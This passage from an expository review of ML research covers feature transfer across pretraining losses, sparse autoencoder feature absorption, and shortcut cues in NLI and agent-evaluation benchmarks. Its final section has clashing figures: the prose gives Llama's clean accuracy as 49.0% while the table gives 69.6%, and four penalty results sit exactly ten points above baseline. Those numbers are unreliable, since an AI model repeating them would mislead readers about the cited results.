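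| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 91.1% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Every alternative loss except squared error gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy than softmax, but softmax gave the best frozen features for most of the eight tasks. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on Cars. The pattern was similar with k-NN classifiers, which scored 28.9% on Cars with the softmax encoder and 19.0% with the cosine softmax encoder.

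The logit penalty discourages large outputs, as did the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues used against gradient starvation. Their penalty helped a network use a digit's shape as well as its colour, but here the logit penalty lowered accuracy on Cars by 12 points. A change that makes a network depend less on a shortcut can therefore also make its features less useful for other tasks.

### Class separation

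Kornblith and colleagues explain these results by how tightly each encoder groups the photographs of a class. They define the distance between two representations as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and class separation as

*R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)*

If two photographs of the same class are on average 0.2 apart, and any two photographs are on average 0.5 apart, *R²* is 0.6. The distance within classes was about 65% of the overall distance with softmax, 36% with cosine softmax, and less than 16% with squared error. Shrinking the differences within a class makes the original labels easier to predict, but a readout needs those differences to tell two models of sports car apart.

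Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new tasks was −0.93. The losses differ in other ways too, so the researchers also varied a single setting, the temperature of cosine softmax. As in InfoNCE, the temperature divides the similarities before the loss turns them into probabilities.

| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Food, linear | Cars, linear |
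|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 73.4% | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 66.0% | 45.1% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 60.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 53.7% | 25.7% |

A short calculation suggests why a higher temperature pulls each class together. Suppose the 999 wrong classes all have the same similarity to a photograph. At a temperature of 0.01, the correct class gets a probability of 96% if its similarity is 0.1 higher than theirs. At 0.08, its similarity has to be 0.8 higher to get the same probability. For the same loss, the photographs of a class must then lie much closer to a single direction.

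Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy on Cars fell by 19 points. Someone choosing among these encoders by ImageNet accuracy would have no reason to avoid the one that did worst on Cars.

Tightly clustered classes help when the new task has the same classes as the old one. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet readouts and fitted new ones to 40,000 photographs that the encoders had not trained on. This time the softmax features did worst, and those with greater class separation did substantially better. Slightly more separation also consistently helped on one other collection, Oxford-IIIT Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. The encoders had overfitted to the choice of classes rather than to the training photographs.

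This also limits what a test on shifted data can detect. The nine losses differed much less on shifted photographs of the same ImageNet classes than on the new tasks. An encoder can therefore perform well on unfamiliar backgrounds and still be poor at distinctions that its training labels did not require.

The encoders may have kept some information about car models despite their low scores on Cars. As with Waterbirds, a linear readout with a penalty on large weights makes less use of directions with little variance, and when classes are tightly clustered, there is little variance in the directions that distinguish one sports car from another. Kornblith and colleagues tuned the penalty for each task, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

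Higher accuracy does not always require greater class separation. Altering the training photographs more heavily raised ImageNet accuracy without changing class separation much. The experiments cover only moderately large networks trained on labeled images, and Kornblith and colleagues suggest that larger datasets with more detailed labels could reduce the conflict between accuracy on the training task and usefulness for other tasks.

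### Why fine-tuning hides the difference

To find which layers the losses affected, the researchers compared 18 networks, two for each loss. For each layer, they measured how similarly the network represented every pair of photographs, then checked whether another network showed the same pattern. The early and middle layers were much alike whatever the loss, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network.

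In the last layer before the readout, 92.8% of activations were above zero with softmax, compared with fewer than 25% with logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error. In earlier layers, the proportions were similar for all the losses.

Fine-tuning changes these late layers a lot, so it can undo most of the original loss's effect on them. After fine-tuning, all nine kinds of network scored between 91.2% and 91.8% on Cars, including the squared-error network, whose frozen features had reached only 15.3%. Averaged over the eight tasks, the best loss beat softmax by 0.2 points, which was not significant.

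Some differences remained after fine-tuning. On SUN397, a scene dataset, the softmax network scored 63.4% and the cosine softmax network 56.9%. But for most of these tasks, the choice of pretraining loss matters little when the encoder is fine-tuned on plenty of labelled data, and far more when it is kept frozen.

### Discarding the projection head

If a training objective mainly affects the layers closest to it, one remedy is to train with extra layers and then discard them. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR do this with a *projection head*, a small network *g* on top of the encoder *f*. During training, the loss compares the outputs *g(f(x))*. Afterwards, researchers discard *g* and use *f(x)* as the representation.

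If one altered copy of a photograph is upside down and the other isn't, any trace of the rotation makes them harder to match, so training pushes the head to remove it. The SimCLR paper measured how much of this information the head removes by training small classifiers to recognise how an image had been altered from its representation before or after the head. Both representations had 2,048 numbers, so a difference in length cannot explain the results.

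| Property to recognise | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation, out of four | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or reduced to its edges | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The head removed almost all information about rotation, though a later task might depend on which way up an object is. Its output was also worse for recognising objects. A linear probe on ImageNet scored more than 10 points higher on the head's input than on its output.

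*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on performance in later tasks and concludes that a good projection head should filter out whatever is irrelevant to the contrastive objective. Controlling how much information the encoder and the head share during training improved this performance on several datasets.

Discarding the head helps only to the extent that the pretext task differs from the later one. *Guillotine Regularization* (2022) tested this by changing how SimCLR chooses its positive pairs. Matching a photograph to similar photographs, instead of to an altered copy of itself, reduced the benefit of discarding the head. Matching it to other photographs with the same label removed the benefit for several later tasks. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that fitting features to the ImageNet classes did little harm on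 Pets, because Pets has many of the same classes.

Discarding the head is only a partial remedy, because it cannot supply a feature that the encoder never learned. Designers also have to know in advance how many layers to discard.

### Better features before the last layer

CLIP-style encoders often have no separate head of this kind, but their last layers can come to act like one. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an encoder that Meta trained with a contrastive loss, first on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on videos. Its final output was excellent for classifying images by comparing them with text. The researchers also tested each layer's output as frozen features for other tasks, such as answering questions about pictures, detecting objects and estimating depth.

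Some intermediate layers matched or nearly matched specialised encoders, including DINOv2 on spatial tasks. In almost all cases, performance dropped rapidly towards the end of the network. The drop was smaller for tasks that resembled the contrastive training, but the final layer did very badly when a language model had to use its features to locate objects.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers connected a language model to different layers of the 50-layer encoder. The captioning scores are not percentages and can exceed 100.

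| Layer | Questions about documents and charts | Captioning | Questions about pictures | Questions about videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

The last layer was the best of the three for captioning, which is close to the encoder's original objective, and by far the worst for reading documents and charts. The researchers also fine-tuned the encoder on 20 million examples in this experiment, so fine-tuning doesn't always remove the effect of that objective.

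The proposed explanation is that the encoder needs several layers to turn its features into a single summary that it can compare with a caption. In a smaller version of the encoder, this took about six layers. The earlier layers contain more general features that don't appear in the final output.

The researchers also measured how each change to the training recipe affected object detection. Together, the changes raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points over ordinary CLIP. Gradually increasing the size of the training images helped considerably. A larger batch and a different optimiser with a high learning rate did not help, although both let the model fit the contrastive loss more closely. This shows that a closer fit can leave the features no better for another use. However, each change was added to the previous ones, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger batch would do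 on its own.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks that use a text's representation, such as classifying or grouping documents. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often about halfway through.

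This comparison somewhat favours the intermediate layers, because the best of many layers would often beat the last one by luck alone. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 16%, or why the best layers are so often in the middle. Most of these models are trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, so the last layer has to supply what that prediction needs, which is different from a summary of a whole document.

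The training loss doesn't directly help in choosing a layer, because it only measures the final output. Someone has to test the layers on the intended task or a similar one, and the best layer may differ between tasks.

### Training for longer

Features can also get worse for one purpose and better for another during a single training run. *DINOv3* (2025) documents this in a self-supervised encoder with 6.7 billion parameters. The encoder divides each photograph into patches and computes a vector for each patch and one for the whole photograph. Its training objective has a part for each kind of vector.

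During training, the developers repeatedly fitted linear readouts to the whole-photograph vectors to classify ImageNet images, and to the patch vectors to label every region of a picture, a task called segmentation. Classification improved throughout. Segmentation improved until about 200,000 training steps and then declined, eventually falling below its early level.

Maps of the similarity between patches show that at 200,000 steps, a patch resembled others on the same object, but by 600,000 steps, it also resembled many unrelated patches. Over the same period, the patch vectors became more like the vector for the whole photograph, and so less specific to their own location.

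The developers set no fixed end to the training so that they could continue for as long as performance on later tasks kept improving. They would have had good reason to continue if they had looked only at classification.

Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, adds a loss that compares the encoder with an earlier version of itself. If *X* holds the patch vectors of one photograph, each scaled to length 1, the matrix *XXᵀ* holds the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. With *S* for the current encoder and *G* for the earlier one, the added loss is

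*‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²*

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. Suppose the earlier encoder gave a cow's ear and the grass a similarity of 0.1, and the current one gives them 0.5. The difference of 0.4 contributes 0.16, and because the pair occurs twice in the matrix, it adds 0.32 to the loss. The vectors themselves may change freely, as long as the similarities between them stay the same.

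The developers introduced this loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved significantly within the next 10,000. In their best configuration, the score on ADE20K, a standard segmentation benchmark, rose from 50.3 to 55.7. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. A reference version from a million steps worked worse than one from 100,000 or 200,000, because its patch vectors had already deteriorated.

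Part of the original objective applied to the patches, unlike in a loss that ignores them, but the part for the whole photograph came to dominate. A good score on a segmentation benchmark also doesn't show that patch vectors will serve other uses well. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) separately measured whether patch vectors record local appearance and whether they match the same part of an object across different views. It compared ordinary Gram anchoring with a version that used a DINO encoder as the reference. In a medium-sized encoder, the DINO version clearly improved matching but had mixed effects on appearance. In a larger one, it improved appearance in the deep layers without consistently improving matching.

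### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to understand a language model have a related problem. They can measure its *activations*, the vector of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, but each number seldom represents just one concept. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers by using a different direction for each concept, with slight overlap between directions.

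A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a much longer vector *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs *x* from *z*:

- *z = ReLU(Ax + a)*
- *x̂ = Bz + b*
- *loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)*

*A*, *a*, *B* and *b* are weights that the SAE learns, and each entry of *z* is a *latent*. When a latent is active, it adds its own direction, one column of *B*, to the reconstruction. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, with strength *λ*, that favors using few latents at a time. SAEs usually keep the columns of *B* at length 1, because otherwise they could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents.

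One way to compare two SAEs is to see which reconstructs new activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. This is a shared-objective evaluation because it measures the two quantities that training optimised. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines the quality of an SAE as how well its latents match meaningful features, which the loss does not measure directly. A better score for reconstruction and sparsity is useful only if the latents also match meaningful features better.

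### Feature absorption

The objective for learned features can conflict with their other uses even when the model's own features are perfectly tidy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains this with two features of words, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". The word "short" starts with S, so the specific feature never occurs without the general one.

Let *s* and *t* be the directions of these two features, at right angles and each of length 1. The activation for "sand" is *s*, and the activation for "short" is *s + t*. An easily understood SAE would have one latent for each feature, and both would be active at 1 for "short". The sparsity penalty offers a cheaper solution:

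1. Turn the direction of the "short" latent so that it points halfway between *s* and *t*. At a strength of √2, or about 1.41, this latent reproduces *s + t* by itself.
2. Switch off the "starts with S" latent for the word "short". If its weights in *A* are *s − t*, it has a value of 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".
3. The reconstruction is still perfect, but "short" now incurs a penalty of 1.41*λ* instead of 2*λ*.

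In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the general feature occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. At those frequencies, the two solutions compare as follows.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sparsity penalty, divided by *λ* | 0.300 | 0.271 |
| How often the general latent is active when its feature is present | 100% | 80% |

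Absorption does as well or better on every term in the loss, in training and on new data, but it makes the SAE less useful for researchers' purposes.

Chanin and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution. Absorption requires this dependence, because a latent that combined the "short" and "starts with S" directions would badly reconstruct any case where "short" occurred without "starts with S".

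### The missing S

The researchers then looked for absorption in real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs released by Google DeepMind that have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They prompted the model to name the first letters of words and trained linear probes to predict those letters from its activations.

In one SAE, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active for most such words but not for "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Latent 1085's direction had about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the probe's direction for S, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

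The researchers switched off one latent at a time to test whether the model used this contribution. For "short", switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other. When they removed the part of the latent's direction that matched the probe and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" component of a latent that seemed to be about one word.

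A researcher who looked only at the examples that most activate latent 6510 would find that they all start with S, and would have no reason to suspect the gap. A similar gap could be serious in a latent that seemed to detect deception.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues count a case of absorption when three conditions hold:

- The probe correctly identifies the letter, but all the main latents for that letter are off.
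- The latent with the largest effect on the answer points slightly in the probe's direction.
- The effect of that latent is clearly larger than the effect of any other.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting examples. The rate is probably an underestimate, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is only weakly active. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of released ones and some they had trained on two other models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time.

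No SAE latent identified first letters as well as the linear probe, and changing the sparsity did not fix this. Latents in very sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but more often activated on words with a different first letter.

### Benchmarks beyond the training loss

*SAEBench* (2025) is a collection of tests meant to measure more than reconstruction and sparsity. One is a version of the first-letter experiment. Another, sparse probing, checks whether a classifier can recognise a property such as a text's language from only a few latents. A third, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes in detail, is an automated test of interpretability. A language model writes a description of each latent from examples, then uses the description to predict which new pieces of text will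 activate the latent. The score is the share of predictions it gets right.

These tests are harder to satisfy with a solution that merely lowers the training loss, but none of them can compare the latents with a language model's real features, which are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating large artificial datasets with known features that correlate, overlap and form hierarchies. They confirm that good reconstruction does not guarantee good latents. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the data better by exploiting the noise from overlapping directions, without learning the true features.

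Artificial data can't show how often the same thing happens in a language model. But the features in these datasets are directions, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to do better on a language model's activations, which may not be so simple.

Designers of new SAEs now also use the first-letter test. *Tree SAE* (2026), whose SAE arranges features in a hierarchy, uses it to measure absorption, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it from letters to families of concepts. Such extensions are valuable because designs chosen for their first-letter scores may improve more on first letters than on anything else.

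### Comparisons with random networks

A good score on these tests might also have little to do with what the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. These SAEs often scored similarly to SAEs from trained models on interpretability and reconstruction, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of choosing the random weights.

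One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations. A latent that activates only on the word "short" is easy to describe and predict, whether or not the network uses the word. Kutluozen and colleagues found the same weakness in linear probes.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random instead. One baseline freezes the directions in *B* at their random starting values and trains the rest of the SAE. Another freezes the weights in *A* at random values. One test replaces the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much the model's predictions change. Both baselines were only modestly worse on this test than fully trained SAEs. A third version, which allowed the directions in *B* to change slightly, matched and sometimes exceeded fully trained standard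 SAEs. In sparse probing with five latents, the frozen baselines were 3% to 8% behind fully trained SAEs.

The experiments on random language models show that latents can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. Those on partly random SAEs show that an SAE can score well on several tests even when most of its directions are not learned. Trained SAEs may still find something real, since a trained SAE and a random one can get similar scores for different reasons.

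### The case for sparse autoencoders

Some earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that SAE latents in a small language model had consistently higher automated interpretability scores than the baselines, especially in the early layers. The advantage remained when the researchers scored latents on random pieces of text instead of the ones that activated them most. The baselines were other ways of choosing directions in the same trained model. The result therefore suggests that SAEs are a good way to divide up activations, but it doesn't address the comparison made by Heap and colleagues, who changed the model itself.

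Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient. They propose that researchers routinely compare them with scores from random models and measure how abstract the latents are. A random network can have a latent for a single word, so a latent that responds to the same idea in many different wordings would be much better evidence of learning.

The comparison with linear probes is also less damaging to SAEs than it may seem, because a probe needs labelled examples of a feature, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE learns without labels and may reveal features that nobody had thought of. This is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration, but it doesn't justify relying on a single latent to detect every case of something dangerous. Chanin and colleagues' results suggest that a probe will miss fewer cases when labelled examples are available.

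Interventions are stronger evidence for individual latents than descriptions are. When Chanin and colleagues switched off latent 1085, the model became worse at spelling "short". An SAE trained on a random language model could not produce that result, because a random model cannot spell. A partly random SAE on a trained model might produce it, so the experiment shows that the model uses this direction, but not that the SAE has divided the activations in the right way.

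## Cues in language data and benchmarks

Researchers usually judge a language model by its answers to a benchmark, but the benchmark's writers can leave cues in it without noticing. The best-studied cases come from *natural language inference*, the task in MultiNLI, which involves deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock". Someone who saw only the hypothesis would not know how many people were on the dock, so they should have to guess the label.

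This pair comes from SNLI, a Stanford collection of about 550,000 pairs. Its developers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. For the woman on the dock, the neutral hypothesis was that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she is not taking money for any of them.

### Classifiers that never saw the premise

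In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier whose only inputs were the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

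The classifier had picked up *annotation artefacts*, patterns that come from the way people produced the data. "Nobody" and "sleeping" indicated a contradiction, since being asleep rules out almost any activity in a caption. So did "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses often had general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones had added details such as "tall" or "sad". Length was also a cue, because neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example turned a caption about two dogs running through a field into a statement about animals outdoors.

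Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" pairs, which this classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have got nearly all the hard pairs wrong, so the best model must also have made considerable use of the premise.

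*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows four of the ten.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 34.3% | 69.0% |
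| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | School science questions and their answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| DPR | The premise, with a noun in place of a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR, the classifier beat the best published result of 80.6%. Some of this success may be legitimate. For example, one SPR hypothesis, that a judge was aware of a dismissal, is likely to be true whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge of the world can be part of understanding language, unlike relying on statistical quirks of a dataset.

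The classifier's results on DPR suggest that it had little commonsense knowledge. One DPR hypothesis is that people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves. A person could reject this without reading the premise, but the classifier did no better than guessing on DPR. Its success on SNLI therefore probably came from word statistics, although DPR has only about 3,400 pairs and may have been too small to learn from.

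### What a partial-input baseline can establish

A *partial-input baseline* is a model trained and tested on only the same part of each example's input. Researchers compare its score with that of guessing.

Partial-input baselines, which are models given only part of each input, can also reveal shortcuts in questions about pictures. If most of the bananas in a dataset are yellow, a model can guess a banana's colour without seeing the photograph. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) cites earlier work in which models answered many questions in VQA, a dataset of questions about images, without the images. It also lists visual dialogue and visual navigation among the tasks where these baselines revealed artefacts.

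A successful baseline shows that the data contain a cue, but not that a model given the full input uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes using counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an example, to test whether the model does. If a new premise changes the correct label but the model keeps its old answer, the model may be ignoring the premise.

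A failed baseline doesn't show that the data are clean, because a cue may be visible only in the full input. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding one code word to each premise and another to its hypothesis. The label depends on the combination:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
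| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so one code word alone does not help predict the label. A model given both code words can get every label right without using the meaning of either sentence.

SNLI contains a milder cue of this kind. BERT scored 70.1% with only the hypothesis and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. For example, it now correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as contradicting a premise ending in "camera". In similar training captions, children were smiling at the camera. A person might also guess from "camera" that the boy is smiling, although Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a person. One noun is still not enough to establish a contradiction.

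The strength of the baseline matters too. SWAG, a test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, was filtered with partial-input and other simple classifiers to remove wrong answers that were too easy to spot. This removed only the cues that those classifiers could find, and BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the test easily.

### Choosing an answer without the question

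In a multiple-choice test, the simplest partial-input baseline uses only the answers. Poliak and colleagues describe an early case from the Story Cloze task, in which a model chooses the better of two endings to a four-sentence story. A linear classifier achieved the best results of its time by comparing the writing style of the endings, without using the story.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studies a test in which a model is given a claim and a reason, and must choose which of two assumptions makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the incorrect one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

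BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. When BERT saw only the two assumptions, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to 71%, which gives 77%, and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire score. The sum is weak evidence because it uses only the best runs. The median score fell from 68% with the assumptions alone to 57% when the reason was added, and to 50% when the claim was added instead.

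The word "not" was the strongest single cue. In 66% of the training items, it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct 65% of the time. In the test set, the assumption containing "not" was correct only 52% of the time, so a rule based on "not" alone would have been little better than guessing, and BERT must have combined it with other cues.

Niven and Kao removed the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption correct. Each assumption is then right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim scores 50%. After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50% on this balanced test, and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result supports this for BERT trained on that dataset, but 1,210 training items may have been too few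 for it to learn the task.

Balancing a test is harder when its items have no natural opposites. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting examples that contain a cue can create a new cue. For instance, if researchers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become evidence against a contradiction.

### Word overlap and HANS

A cue can also involve both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The rule usually works in MultiNLI, where 2,158 training pairs support it and 261 contradict it. They built a test called HANS for this rule and two narrower versions of it. The table gives an example of each rule failing.

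| Rule: the premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Any complete clause within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which had scored 84% on MultiNLI itself. All four recognised nearly every entailment in HANS. On the other pairs, where guessing would give 50%, most scores were below 10%. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in the first row, BERT was never right. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and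 the other pairs (77%), so they did not share the models' bias.

The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs of the same types to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. BERT could therefore learn to avoid the rule, but training on MultiNLI had done little to discourage it. New examples can also teach a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues left out the passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses but kept those that don't, BERT got every example of the missing type wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

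In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) question how far word overlap explains low scores on HANS. They compare HANS with MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
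| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

Joshi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as sentences beginning with "Probably". This is a fair objection to using HANS to measure how often models make such mistakes on ordinary text. But unfamiliar grammar alone would not explain why almost all of BERT's errors went in the same direction. BERT seems to rely on word overlap when it can't process the grammar.

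The MultiNLI scores may also be inflated. In 133 of the 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could use this difference as a second shortcut to handle those pairs.

### The last step of a failed run

More recent benchmarks also contain cues. Some test whether a model, called the judge, can explain the failure of an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps. The judge reads the record of a failed run and picks the step that caused the failure.

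*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines baselines that use only a step's position in the record to find the decisive step in a failed run. In τ-bench, which includes airline customer service, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures. For the rest, the "correct" step is set by convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the step labelled correct is almost always the one at which the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step is almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, position was hardly better than random guessing, and the correct step was usually near the middle of the run.

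This baseline shows that the labels contain a cue, but a judge could still be reading the whole record. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether a judge relies on a cue by moving that cue within a record while leaving the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible.

The audit reports gains and losses separately because this is more informative than comparing overall scores. Suppose a position rule is right in 60% of runs and a judge in 65%. The judge may have solved 5% that the rule missed and lost none that the rule solved, or it may have solved 25% and lost 20%.

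### Capital letters and speaker labels

Singh (2026) planted cues in the training data of two newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each has about a billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. The study, *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, appeared at the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

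One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lowercase in a chosen share of the training examples, and left the rest unchanged. When trained without this cue, Llama scored 93.2% on clean test sentences and Gemma 91.8%. When 99% of the training examples had the cue, these scores fell to 49.0% and 60.2%. Both models did far better on test sentences that had the cue.

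The damage was much smaller when a lower share of training examples had the cue. At 95%, the gap between cued and clean test sentences was 17.8 points for Llama and 19.0 for Gemma. At 99%, it was about 51 points for Llama and 39 for Gemma. The last few clean training examples evidently made a large difference, as gradient starvation theory would predict.

Other experiments began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:", or used training pairs from MultiNLI that favoured the word-overlap rule. The speaker prefix hurt performance less than capitals did. With the prefix on 99% of its training examples, Gemma still scored 84.2% on clean sentences.

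To explain the difference, Singh measures how *entangled* a shortcut is with the task. At each layer, one linear probe learns to predict the task label from the model's activations, and another learns to predict the shortcut. If *w₁* and *w₂* are the weights of the two probes, the entanglement is

*|w₁ · w₂| / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)*

The overlap between the task probe and the shortcut probe is the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. For weights of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6, so a change along the shortcut's direction would also change the task score. If the two directions were at right angles, that change would not affect the task score, even if the shortcut probe could identify the shortcut perfectly.

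The remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalizes entanglement in the last layer. Singh compared it with Just Train Twice, an existing method that trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them five times as much weight in a second round of training. The table shows accuracy on examples without the shortcut, after training on data in which 99% of examples had it.

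| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | Entanglement penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

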